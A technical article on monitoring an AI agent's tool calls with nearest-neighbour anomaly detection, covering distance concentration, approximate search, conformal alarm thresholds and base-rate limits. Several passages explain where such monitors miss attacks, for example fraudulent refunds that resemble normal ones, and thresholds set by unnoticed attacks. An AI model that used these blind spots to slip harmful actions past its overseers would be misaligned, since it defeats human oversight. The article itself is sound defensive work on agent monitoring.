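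The test used 5,285 normal runs from another attack-free day and 35 attacks. Liao and Vemuri tried values of k between 5 and 25, and 10 worked best. The detector caught 10 of the attacks without a false alarm. With a stricter threshold, it caught all 35 and flagged 23 normal runs, a false-positive rate of 0.44%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers compared settings on the test data. An attack also counted as caught if the detector flagged any program run in its session, which gave the detector many chances to catch a long attack.

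System calls, like tool calls, record what a program asks other software to do. But the 50 frequencies would show only that an agent had issued a refund, not the amount or recipient.

*A Comparative Study of Anomaly Detection Schemes in Network Intrusion Detection* (Lazarevic, Ertoz and colleagues, 2003) compared four detectors on simulated network traffic commissioned by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The researchers trained each detector on 5,000 normal connections. The features included counts of packets and bytes, and the number of recent connections from the same source. The nearest-neighbour detector used k = 1 and an alarm threshold that 2% of the training connections exceeded. The researchers tested attacks made up of bursts of connections separately from single-connection attacks, and counted a burst as caught if the detector flagged more than half of its connections.

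| Detector | Bursts caught, of 19 | Single-connection attacks caught, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 14 | 9 |
| LOF | 13 | 14 |
| One-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most normal data | 12 | 11 |
| Distance from the mean, adjusted for how features vary together | 11 | 8 |

The nearest-neighbour detector did well on bursts, which push the counts of recent connections far above normal. It did worse on single-connection attacks, where it had a false-alarm rate of 2%. The gap between it and LOF was largest for attempts to gain access from a remote machine, such as guessing a password. LOF caught 7 of these 11 attempts, and the nearest-neighbour detector caught 1. Lazarevic and colleagues suggest that most single-connection attacks lay close to dense groups of normal connections, where the plain distance was too small to raise an alarm.

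Two of the bursts show the same trade-off. In an attack that overwhelmed a server with 1,000 connections, mixed with normal traffic, LOF flagged 752 connections and the nearest-neighbour detector flagged 62. In a 137-connection scan for open ports, LOF flagged 15 and the nearest-neighbour detector flagged 118. The researchers explain that another such scan fell in a sparse region of the normal data. A large distance there is normal compared with the distances between nearby points, which LOF uses as its standard, but it still exceeds a fixed threshold.

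A single harmful refund resembles the single-connection attacks more than the bursts, which favours LOF for the shop. But the evidence comes from only 25 attacks in simulated traffic, and Lazarevic and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation lacked the background noise of real networks. They also ran LOF on live traffic at the University of Minnesota, where it found intrusions that the signature-based system Snort had missed, but they could not measure its recall because nobody had labelled the traffic.

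Later comparisons have not produced a clear winner. Gu and colleagues tested detectors on more than 20,000 synthetic benchmarks and counted a detector as failing when its AUROC was not significantly better than chance. The mean distance to k neighbours failed on 56% of them, the k-th distance on 58% and LOF on 60%. Isolation forest, which measures how quickly random splits of the data separate a point from the rest, failed on 55%. The benchmarks deliberately varied in difficulty, so these rates are a better guide to how the methods rank than to how often they would fail in use. On 23 real data sets, LOF did worse than the other methods, which performed about equally well. In these tests the anomalies were mixed into the data that the detectors searched, whereas a one-class detector starts with a log that should contain no anomalies.

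### Why distances blur in many dimensions

These early detectors used a few dozen features, but a sentence embedding can have 384 or more. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, showed in 1999 that distances can lose their value as the number of dimensions grows. Let $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ be the distances from a new point to the nearest and farthest stored points. If the spread of distances shrinks relative to their average as the number of dimensions $m$ grows, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$

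$$\lim_{m\to\infty} P\left[D_{\max} \le (1+\varepsilon)\, D_{\min}\right] = 1$$

As the number of dimensions grows, the farthest point eventually becomes almost as close as the nearest. Researchers call this concentration of distances. In simulations by Beyer and colleagues, it appeared with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

The reason is that a squared distance is a sum over all the features. If the features vary independently, high and low terms cancel out, and the sum stays close to its average. Suppose 384 features each take random values between 0 and 1. The average squared distance between two points is 64, so a typical distance is 8, and about 95% of distances fall between 7.5 and 8.5. If a harmful call is ordinary in 383 features and as extreme as possible in one, that feature raises a typical distance from 8 to at most about 8.05, which is too small a change to distinguish from ordinary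 variation. The same change would be obvious if calls had only two features in total.

When distances concentrate, a small amount of noise is also likely to change which points are closest, as *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out. In a monitor, a harmless change of wording could then change which logged calls an analyst sees beside an alarm.

Some points, known as hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a large share of the data. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each of 10,000 random points appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. They then measured the skewness of these counts, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points have very high counts. For uniformly distributed points and Euclidean distance, the skewness rose from 0.12 in 3 dimensions to 1.54 in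 20 and 5.45 in 100. The hubs are points slightly closer than average to the centre of the data. Many other points, called antihubs, appear in few neighbour lists or none.

In the shop's log, an email with no unusual details might become a hub, the closest match for many unrelated calls. The analyst would learn little about those calls from the match. Hubs affect the score itself less when they come only from the concentration of distances, because such a hub is only slightly closer than the other candidates. Scoring a call by how often it appears in other calls' neighbour lists would be much riskier. According to *CFOF* (2019), which proposes a different anomaly score, scoring by these counts makes the vast majority of points in high-dimensional data outliers with identical scores.

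Cosine distance may reduce the problem. Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2024), in *Down with the Hierarchy*, counted how often searches visited each stored point. The counts became more skewed as dimensions increased with Euclidean distance, but the researchers found no dramatic skew with cosine distance, even at 1,024 and 1,536 dimensions. Radovanović and colleagues had found that cosine distance prevented hubs in normally distributed random data, but they did not expect this to hold in most practical settings. The shop can check its own log for hubs by counting how often each call appears among the nearest neighbours of other calls.

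### When low-dimensional structure helps

Beyer and colleagues identify cases in which distances do not concentrate and nearest neighbours stay meaningful, including new points that match a stored point exactly or closely, data that fall into separate clusters, and data that lie along a line however many features describe them. Logs of tool calls have some of these properties, because agents repeat many calls almost word for word and calls to different tools tend to form separate clusters. However, Beyer and colleagues warn that the nearest neighbour within a cluster quickly loses its meaning as dimensions increase. An embedding might therefore separate refunds from emails easily but be little help in identifying which refund is fraudulent.

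More generally, what matters is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) explains that embedded data usually lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An operator can estimate the intrinsic dimension near a call from its neighbour distances:

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}_k(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

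If the three nearest calls lie at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is 1.4. If they lie at 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, it is about 19, because neighbours lie at nearly the same distance when many directions are available. Three neighbours are too few for a reliable estimate, so in practice the operator would use more and average the estimates over many calls.

Maghrebi, Eslami and Dayan (2026), in *A Power Law in Logarithm's Clothing*, measured the intrinsic dimension of a million embeddings from each of several collections. It was about 46.5 for OpenAI embeddings with 1,536 dimensions and about 30 for 768-dimensional embeddings of Wikipedia text. These values are far below the nominal dimensions, but well above the 10 to 15 at which Beyer and colleagues saw distances in random data become hard to tell apart. For most collections the estimate also rose as the sample grew, so an estimate from a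 small log may be too low for a larger one. The shop's calls are more uniform than encyclopedia articles and may vary in fewer directions, but this needs measuring.

Low-dimensional structure helps only if harmful calls fall outside it. If refunds vary mainly in amount, card and order number, a call that dumps the customer database is far outside that pattern. But a refund to a stranger's card fits the pattern and may be close to normal refunds whatever the intrinsic dimension.

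The data sets with many features in the benchmarks by Gu and colleagues show how much performance can vary.

| Data set | Features | AUROC, mean distance to k neighbours | AUROC, LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancer | 30 | 0.978 | 0.810 |
| ionosphere | 33 | 0.983 | 0.945 |
| madelon | 500 | 0.561 | 0.545 |
| isolet | 617 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| letter | 617 | 0.716 | 0.785 |
| gisette | 4,970 | 0.570 | 0.675 |

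Both methods did much better on the two data sets with about 30 features, and LOF led on three of the four larger ones. The data sets also differ in other ways, so the number of features may not be the only cause. The mean distance beat the k-th distance on all six data sets, though sometimes by less than 0.01.

Theory offers little reassurance at the shop's scale. Gu and colleagues bound the error in the estimated neighbour distances for new points, and the bound shrinks as the log grows relative to the number of dimensions. It depends on the quantity

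$$\beta_n = \sqrt{\frac{4}{n}\left((d+1)\ln 2n + \ln\frac{8}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. In their proof, $\beta_n^2$ is part of the possible error in a probability, so it has to be well below 1 to be useful. For 10,000 calls, 384 dimensions and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 1.5. The bound covers the worst case and ignores low intrinsic dimension, so the detector may still work, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

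### Searching the log quickly

Finding the exact neighbours requires measuring the distance to every logged call, which is practical for a small log. In tests from 2016, comparing one item with 60,000 stored images of 784 numbers each took 22 milliseconds. The shop's 10,000 embeddings of 384 numbers need about a twelfth of that arithmetic, which would take roughly 2 milliseconds at the same speed. A log of 100 million calls would take 10,000 times as long, about 20 seconds, which is too slow for a gateway that holds each call until the score is ready. FT-ANN, the detector for web API requests, uses approximate search to save time.

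The 2016 timings come from *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016), which introduced HNSW, one of the most widely used search methods. HNSW links each stored item to some of its close neighbours and finds neighbours by following these links. The links form several layers. The bottom layer contains every item, and each higher layer contains a smaller random sample with longer links.

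To add a call, HNSW draws the call's highest layer at random, then searches for neighbours in each of the call's layers and links it to at most M of them. With the usual setting and M = 16, one call in 16 reaches the second layer, one in 256 the third, and so on. HNSW chooses the closest candidate first, and accepts another only if that candidate is closer to the new call than to any neighbour already chosen. This can exclude some of the closest M candidates, but it spreads the links in different directions and helps to connect separate clusters.

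A search then proceeds as follows.

1. Start at a fixed entry point in the top layer and measure its distance to the new call.
2. Look at the items linked to the current one and move to whichever is closest to the new call. Repeat until no linked item is closer.
3. Drop to the next layer and continue from the same item, until the search reaches the bottom layer.
4. In the bottom layer, keep a list of the best items found so far, up to a fixed length called ef. Repeatedly take the closest item whose links remain unexplored, measure the distances to its linked items, and add any that improve the list.
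5. Stop when the closest unexplored item is farther away than the worst item on a full list, and return the closest k.

The operator chooses three main settings. The first, M, controls the number of links. Malkov and Yashunin recommend values from 5 to 48, with higher values for high-dimensional data. The second, efConstruction, is the length of the candidate list used while building the graph. A longer list gives better links but takes more time. The third, ef, controls how thorough each search is and must be at least k. A higher ef finds more of the true neighbours but requires more distance calculations.

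The links typically take 60 to 450 bytes per item. With M = 16 they take about 150 bytes, a small addition to the 1,536 bytes that a 384-number embedding occupies in a standard format. Munyampirwa and colleagues found that the upper layers are unnecessary for high-dimensional data. On 13 benchmark data sets, a version with only the bottom layer was about as fast and accurate and used less memory. They attribute this to hubs, whose links to many parts of the graph let a search cross it quickly. These hubs also make alarms harder for an analyst to interpret.

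The computation needed to search a growing log rises faster than Malkov and Yashunin expected. They argued that it rises with the logarithm of the number of items, and supported this with tests on low-dimensional data. Maghrebi and colleagues tested HNSW and a similar method, Vamana, on eight data sets while holding search recall fixed. Search recall is the share of the true k nearest neighbours that a search returns, not the share of attacks that the detector catches. At recall targets from 90% to 99%, the number of distance calculations mostly grew as $N^c$, where $N$ is the number of items and $c$ lies between 0 and 1. If $c$ were 0.3, a log ten times as large would double the work per search, which is still far less work than checking every logged call. Growth slowed on the two data sets that were largest relative to their intrinsic dimension.

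If the operator leaves the settings unchanged as the log grows, each search takes only slightly more computation, but recall falls. Maghrebi and colleagues recorded significant drops. They describe the usual remedy, which is to periodically compare a sample of searches with exact ones and raise ef when recall falls below the target.

### How search errors change the score

A missed neighbour can change the k-NN score in only one direction, provided that the distances to the calls the search does return are exact. Suppose the search returns $k$ different logged calls at distances $\hat{r}_1 \le \dots \le \hat{r}_k$. These calls are a selection from the log, and the i-th closest call in a selection cannot be closer than the i-th closest in the whole log. Therefore

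$$\hat{r}_i(x) \ge r_i(x) \quad \text{for every } i \le k$$

Errors in an approximate nearest-neighbour search can only raise the k-th distance and the mean distance or leave them unchanged. With a fixed threshold, these errors can add false alarms, but every call that an exact search would flag is still flagged.

Missing a neighbour causes a larger error when the next one is much farther away. In the five-call example with k = 1, a search for a repeat of the rare email might miss the entry at (6,6) and return the refund at (1,1), raising the score from 0 to 7.07. A routine refund has thousands of close matches, so missing one barely changes its score. Search recall could therefore average 95% even if the scores for rare work were seriously wrong, so the shop should measure recall separately for its less common tools. Malkov and Yashunin found that simpler ways of linking items left searches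 stuck at the boundaries of clusters, which is where this problem would arise.

As the log grows, an approximate search with fixed settings can lose recall, which makes normal calls score higher than they should. False alarms may then increase even though the agent's behaviour has not changed, and an operator could mistake the increase for drift. Running the same calls through an exact search would show whether lost recall is the cause.

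The result holds only if the threshold is fixed. If the operator calibrates the threshold with the same imperfect search, inflated scores may raise it too, and some harmful calls may then score below it. The result also does not extend to LOF, which compares the density around a call with the density around its neighbours. If the search misses neighbours of the logged calls, it underestimates the density around them, and a harmful call nearby can get a lower LOF than it should.

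Compression removes the guarantee as well. To save memory, some systems replace each embedding with a shorter code and measure distances to the approximation that the code describes. Malkov and Yashunin compared HNSW with the Faiss library on 200 million image descriptions. HNSW used 64 gigabytes of memory, while Faiss used 23.5 to 30 with compressed vectors. If $y$ is a logged call and $\hat{y}$ its compressed version, the distance can be wrong by up to the size of the compression error, in either direction:

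$$\left|\,d(x,\hat{y}) - d(x,y)\,\right| \le d(y,\hat{y})$$

Suppose compression moves the logged refund at (1,1) to (1.5,1.5). Its distance from the strange call at (3,3) falls from 2.83 to 2.12, which could hide an attack. Its distance from the ordinary call at (0.5,0.5) rises from 0.71 to 1.41. An operator can use the compressed vectors to find candidates and then recompute their distances from the full embeddings. The returned distances are then exact, and any remaining search errors can only raise the k-NN score.

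## Setting the alarm threshold

A nearest-neighbour score leads to an alarm only once the operator has chosen a threshold. The shop has no confirmed attacks, so it cannot search for the value that best separates harmful calls from normal ones. It can only decide what share of normal calls it is willing to flag. If it accepts a false-positive rate $\alpha$ of 1%, it sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of normal calls. In symbols,

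$$\tau_\alpha = \min\left\{\tau : \frac{\#\{i : s_i > \tau\}}{n} \le \alpha\right\}$$

where # counts the calls that meet the condition. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, use a rule of this kind for a detector that examines nearest neighbours inside an image classifier.

The rule controls false alarms but not recall, which depends on how far harmful calls lie from normal ones. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations rather than its tool calls. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual runs. With a threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 test cases in which the agent carried out an injected instruction.

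### Scoring the normal calls

Scoring the logged calls against the log gives a set of normal scores, but each call is then its own nearest neighbour, at distance 0. With k = 1, every logged call would score 0, the threshold would be 0, and any new call that was not an exact copy of a logged one would raise an alarm. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), which describes a software library, calls such scores "worthless". The mistake is harder to notice with a larger k. The k-th neighbour of a logged call is really its (k − 1)-th among the other calls, so the threshold is too low and false alarms exceed the target.

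Zhao and Saligrama (2009), in *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs*, gave nearest-neighbour scores an explicit false-alarm level. They remove each logged point from the log before scoring it, which is known as leave-one-out scoring. In the five-call example with k = 1, the four refunds then score 1 and the rare email scores 7.07. A new call $x$ gets the share of logged calls $x_i$ whose own distance is at least as large:

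$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{\#\{i : r_k(x_i) \ge r_k(x)\}}{n}$$

The detector raises an alarm if this share is at most $\alpha$. On artificial data with 108 normal test points, a target false-alarm rate of 5% produced an actual rate of 6%, and a target of 8% produced 9%.

Zhao and Saligrama also proved that, as the log grows, the method approaches the most powerful test for its false-alarm level if anomalies are spread evenly over the feature space. Fraudulent refunds that imitate real ones are not spread evenly, so the result does not cover them.

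An agent's calls within one session often resemble each other, so a logged call may have a close match from its own session, which the first call of a new session cannot have. The shop should therefore score each logged call only against calls from other sessions.

Alternatively, the shop could set aside 999 of its logged calls for calibration and keep the other 9,001 for reference. The monitor then searches the same 9,001 calls for the neighbours of both calibration calls and new calls, so their scores are comparable. But if the log has only three examples of some rare task, setting aside one or two of them makes the next example more likely to raise an alarm.

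### The conformal p-value

Conformal methods turn scores into error rates by ranking them. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the standard p-value for a new call with score $s_{\text{new}}$ and $n$ calibration scores:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{n + 1}$$

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that any reordering of the calibration calls and the new call would have been equally likely. If the new call is normal and exchangeable with the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n + 1$ ranks. The chance that it is among the $m$ highest is $m/(n+1)$, or less if scores tie. Therefore

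$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha$$

This holds even if the embedding is poor, although the monitor will then catch few attacks. The mean-distance score can be used in this method directly. *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (2021) credits Laxhammar and Falkman (2010) with using the sum of the k nearest distances for conformal anomaly detection.

With 999 calibration calls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001, however strange the new call is. At $\alpha$ = 1%, the detector raises an alarm when the new score exceeds the tenth-highest calibration score. If the ten highest scores come from unnoticed attacks, the threshold will be set by an attack, and similar attacks may pass. Staff can check the ten highest-scoring calls in a few minutes. They should remove only calls that are actually harmful, because removing unusual but legitimate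 calls would lower the threshold and raise the false-positive rate above 1%.

Hennhöfer and colleagues caution that not all methods that reuse the same data for fitting and calibration have the exact guarantee that a split provides. For k-NN distances, however, leave-one-out scoring keeps that guarantee. Adding the new call to the log and scoring all $n + 1$ calls against each other would treat every call alike, so the ranking argument would apply. Leave-one-out scoring instead compares the logged calls only with each other. This removes one candidate neighbour from each logged call, so their distances rise or stay the same. The new call's p-value then also rises or stays the same, so a false alarm becomes no more likely. The argument requires an exact search and exchangeable calls.

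The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the shop might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain how the true false-positive rate varies between sets. For independent calls and continuous scores, it follows a Beta distribution:

$$\text{false-positive rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n + 1 - \ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

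With 999 calibration calls and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the true rate falls between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues offer a correction that holds, with a chosen confidence, for the particular set in use, but it makes small p-values larger. With 1,000 calibration calls and 90% confidence, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046.

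A detector can fail to raise any alarms if too many runs tie for the highest score. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which describes a different kind of monitor that warns of failing agent runs, reports 48 tests with a false-alarm limit of 10%. In 25 of them, the monitor raised no alarms because its scores were so coarse that many successful runs shared the highest value, and no threshold could separate them from failures. Distances between embeddings rarely tie for the highest value, but distances based only on tool names could.

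### One threshold or one per tool

A single threshold limits the average false-positive rate over all tools. If tool $t$ makes up a share $w_t$ of normal calls and has a false-positive rate $f_t$, the overall rate is

$$f = \sum_t w_t f_t$$

Suppose emails make up a quarter of the shop's calls and have by far the highest scores. A threshold that flags the top 1% of all calls then flags the top 4% of emails. Emails produce all the false alarms, and the threshold is too high to catch the fraudulent refund in the earlier LOF example. A separate threshold for refunds, perhaps 0.1, would catch it.

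In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a different method. Their monitor scores each argument of a tool call by comparing its similarity to untrusted text with its similarity to the user's request. They limit the share of arguments that an attacker has changed and the monitor has allowed, rather than the share of false alarms. Recipients, payment accounts and similar arguments made up about 12% of their data, so a 1% limit across all arguments could permit violations in about 8% of that group. Under eight changes of attack or model, separate thresholds for different kinds of argument met a 2% limit every time, while a single calibrated threshold met it 57.5% of the time. However, in the main comparison, the monitor blocked or altered 30.6% of harmless arguments with separate thresholds, against 16.4% with a single threshold.

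Separate thresholds also need enough data for each tool. If the shop adds a tool for cancelling orders and has logged only 20 calls to it, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a detector with a 1% target can never raise an alarm for this tool. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026), which concerns classifiers, gives the general condition that a group with fewer than $1/\alpha - 1$ examples gets an infinite threshold. A 1% target therefore needs 99 calls, and a 5% target needs 19. At 5%, the shop could use the highest of the 20 scores as the threshold, but by the formula from Bates and colleagues, the true false-positive rate would exceed 10% about one time in eight. Holding out half of the calls would be worse, because ten calibration calls are too few for any target below 9%.

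Under a single threshold, by contrast, the detector could flag every call to the new tool and add just 0.2 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, because those calls are only 0.2% of the total.

A compromise is to pool tools. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, group image classes with similar score distributions and calibrate one threshold for each group. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 examples of login credentials per calibration set and pooled them with other high-risk arguments. The guarantee then covers the pool as a whole, not credentials alone. For a tool as rare as order cancellation, the shop could have staff review every call. They would review about 20 per 10,000 calls, compared with the 100 false alarms the shop already accepts at a 1% rate.

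### Calls in the same session

At a false-positive rate of 1% per call, false alarms accumulate quickly in long sessions. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a normal 50-call session is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%$$

False alarms within a session are rarely independent. One customer with an unusual problem can cause an unusual search, an unusual refund and an unusual email. Gao gives bounds that hold under any form of dependence. If each of $n$ calls has false-positive rate $f$, the share of sessions with at least one false alarm lies between $f$ and $nf$, here 1% and 50%. The low end applies if the false alarms all fall in the same few sessions, and the high end if no session has more than one.

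Dependence between calls also weakens the calibration. If the 999 calibration calls come from 20 long sessions, they may carry little more information than 20 independent calls. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) replaces full exchangeability with the weaker condition that groups are exchangeable with each other and observations are exchangeable within each group. Even this is too strong for an agent's calls, because their order within a session matters. A lookup comes before a refund, and swapping them would produce a different kind of session.

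The operator can avoid the problem by making the session the unit of calibration. The shop takes the highest score in each normal session and computes the p-value from these maxima. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a failure detector for two-armed robots this way and points out that the maxima can be exchangeable even if the steps within each run are not. A session exceeds the threshold as soon as one of its calls does, so the gateway can still stop that call before it runs.

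Another approach is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of steps, as *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes for an image generator. For 50-call sessions and a 1% target, each call would get 0.02%, and the shop would need 4,999 calibration sessions to set a finite threshold, compared with 99 when using session maxima.

*ConfGuard* (2026) compared two ways of calibrating the alarm thresholds of a monitor for maintenance agents. Calibrating on separate time windows of engine data produced more false alarms than the limit of 5% per window. Calibrating on each engine's whole history brought the false alarm rate below that limit on both data sets.

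Long sessions have more chances to produce a high score, so a threshold based on session maxima may cause most false alarms to fall on the customers with the most complicated cases. Separate thresholds for short and long sessions would help, but each group needs enough data of its own. Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent normal units to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The same formula gives 299 for a 1% rate.

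Even with enough calibration sessions, a threshold will not be reliable if later sessions differ from them. Gao used 100 calibration cases from AgentDojo, each consisting of ten attempts at one task, and set thresholds to target a 10% false-alarm rate. The monitors flagged 18.7% to 20% of the test cases that contained safe attempts. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of so many false alarms from the monitor at 18.7% would have been about 0.2%. Drift in the shop's work could break exchangeability in the same way.

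### Base rates and precision

A false-positive rate does not tell the shop how many of its alarms will be correct. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Suppose one call in 10,000 is harmful, recall is 0.9 and the false-positive rate is 1%. In a million calls, 100 are harmful and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 normal calls, so precision is 90/10,089, or about 0.9%. Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 1%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%. Setting a threshold that strict requires more than 11,000 calibration calls, which is more than the shop's log contains.

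Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that one record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of alarms would be correct if recall were perfect, and 58% if it were 0.7. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach such a low rate while catching a useful share of intrusions. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms could be genuine, and Axelsson expected security staff to stop responding.

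Axelsson acknowledged that the frequencies were assumptions, but later records from a real security team also show far more alerts than true attacks. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 115 million network alerts collected from four years at one operations centre, or about 79,000 a day. In a talk on the study, Yang (2024) said there were 227 reports of true attacks over two decades.

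How much false alarms matter depends on the number of calls and on what an alarm does. The shop's 10,000 calls took some weeks, so a 1% rate would give staff a few false alarms a day, which they could read. At the same rate, a company with a million calls a day would get about 10,000 false alarms a day, too many for staff to read. Blocking every flagged call automatically would be harder to justify, even for the shop, because it would interrupt about 100 legitimate calls for each harmful one.

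### Grouping and ranking alerts

Grouping alarms by session saves reading time, because an analyst needs to open each trace only once, but by itself it does little to improve precision. Suppose sessions have 50 calls and each harmful call falls in a different session, so that one session in 200 is harmful. If the shop keeps the 1% threshold per call and errors are independent, it will flag 39.5% of normal sessions, and only about 1% of flagged sessions will be harmful. If it instead sets the threshold using the highest score in each session, so that it flags 1% of normal sessions, and still catches 90% of harmful ones, precision rises to 31%. The stricter threshold will probably reduce recall, but even at 50% recall, precision would be 20%.

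The shop can also rank sessions and review only as many as staff have time for. *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach to emails that try to steal passwords. Its score for an event is the number of other events that look at least as harmless in every feature, not a nearest-neighbour distance. In a talk on the work, Ho (2017) reported that the detector processed 370 million emails over about four years with a budget of ten alerts a day, and found 17 of 19 attacks. The security team typically handled about 240 alerts a day, so the detector added little work.

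Ranking did not remove the base-rate problem. If the detector used its full budget, it raised about 14,600 alerts, of which roughly 0.1% were these attacks. The team could tolerate such low precision because the budget capped its workload. But if the shop's budget is five sessions a day and an attack produces 30 harmful ones in a day, at least 25 will go unread.

Statistical methods can instead target the share of alerts that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Hennhöfer and colleagues include in their software, sorts the p-values of $m$ calls from lowest to highest. It finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th p-value is at most $j\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of false alerts, and flags the $j$ calls with the lowest p-values. But if the shop screens 10,000 calls and accepts that half of its alerts will be false, a lone harmful call needs a p-value of 0.00005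 to be flagged, which requires 19,999 calibration calls. With 999 calibration calls, the procedure would usually flag nothing.

The monitor can also wait for more evidence before raising an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a way to accumulate p-values over a stream. One version starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ after each session. A session with p = 0.001 multiplies the score by 15.8, and one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If the alarm level is 100, one session with p = 0.001 is not enough, but two in a row bring the score to 250. The chance that normal sessions ever reach 100 is at most 1%, provided that each p-value remains valid given the earlier ones, which a fixed calibration set does not ensure. This method suits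 repeated attacks better than a single theft of customer data, which may be over before a second odd session occurs.

Whichever method the shop uses, it cannot estimate recall if staff review only the highest scores, because nobody looks at the sessions the detector scores as normal. Reading a few of those sessions at random each week would show whether harmful calls are common among them, but at a rate of one in 200 sessions, staff would have to read hundreds to expect to find more than one or two.

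## Results on web API requests

Measuring recall requires data with labelled attacks, and several such data sets exist for web traffic. A web API (application programming interface) accepts requests from other programs over the web, much as a tool accepts calls from an agent. In *Few-Shot API Attack Anomaly Detection in a Classification-by-Retrieval Framework* (2024), Aharon, Dubin and colleagues introduced FT-ANN, which applies nearest-neighbour detection to these requests. The journal version is *A classification-by-retrieval framework for few-shot anomaly detection to detect API injection* (2025).

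### From request to distance

FT-ANN starts by decoding special characters, decompressing the request body and converting everything to lower case. It then checks the headers, which carry details such as the server's address and the client's software, against fixed rules. For example, each part of an IPv4 address must be below 256. Headers that pass can skip the later steps. FT-ANN also replaces some characters with general labels, so a single non-numeric character becomes "chr" and a colon becomes "colon". According to Aharon and colleagues, most requests then become identical to others, which could erase a difference that matters.

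A FastText model turns the simplified text into 100 numbers. The researchers trained it on 1,061,095 normal requests collected by crawling a random sample of popular websites. They argue that the model needs no retraining for a new API. If the same were true of tool calls, the shop could use an embedding model trained on other companies' calls and keep its own 10,000 calls for the reference log.

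FT-ANN stores the vectors of normal requests in an HNSW index and measures cosine distance. It compares a new request only with logged requests to the same endpoint, meaning the same host, path and method (such as GET for reading data or POST for sending it). For the shop, it would compare refunds only with refunds. Each endpoint also has its own threshold.

### A ratio instead of a distance

FT-ANN rescales the distances before it applies the threshold. If $X$ is the distance to one of the neighbours, the rescaled value is

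$$X' = 1 - \frac{X}{\max(X)}$$

FT-ANN then compares the highest rescaled value, which belongs to the closest neighbour, with the endpoint's threshold. If the maximum covers the $k$ neighbours of a single request, the score is

$$s(x) = 1 - \frac{r_1(x)}{r_k(x)}$$

and a low score indicates an anomaly. This is a ratio of distances, so a request ten times as far from every neighbour gets the same score.

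In the earlier five-call example with k = 2, the ordinary refund would score 0 because its two closest neighbours are equally far away. The repeated email would score 1, and the call unlike anything in the log would score 0.22, so any threshold that flagged that call would also flag the refund. With k = 1, every request without an exact match would score 0. If all k neighbours match exactly, the formula divides zero by zero, so the program needs a separate rule.

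The ratio works better when normal requests repeat. A repeated request has a neighbour at distance 0 and scores 1, as long as its k-th neighbour differs from it. A request with an injected command may be about equally far from all its neighbours and so score near 0. On such traffic, FT-ANN would mostly test whether a request has a near-exact match in the log.

The published description could also mean that the maximum is taken over many requests. Every distance would then be divided by the same constant, so the ranking would not change and the score would still measure distance. ArielCyber's *Code & Software* lists the FT-ANN program as open source, so an operator can check which maximum the program uses before copying the formula.

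### The CSIC 2010 test

The Spanish National Research Council created CSIC 2010 by generating traffic for a small online shop. The training set has 36,000 normal requests, and the test set has another 36,000 normal requests and 25,065 anomalous ones. The anomalous requests include injected database commands, malicious scripts and attempts to read private files. Others are only mistakes, such as an invalid national ID number.

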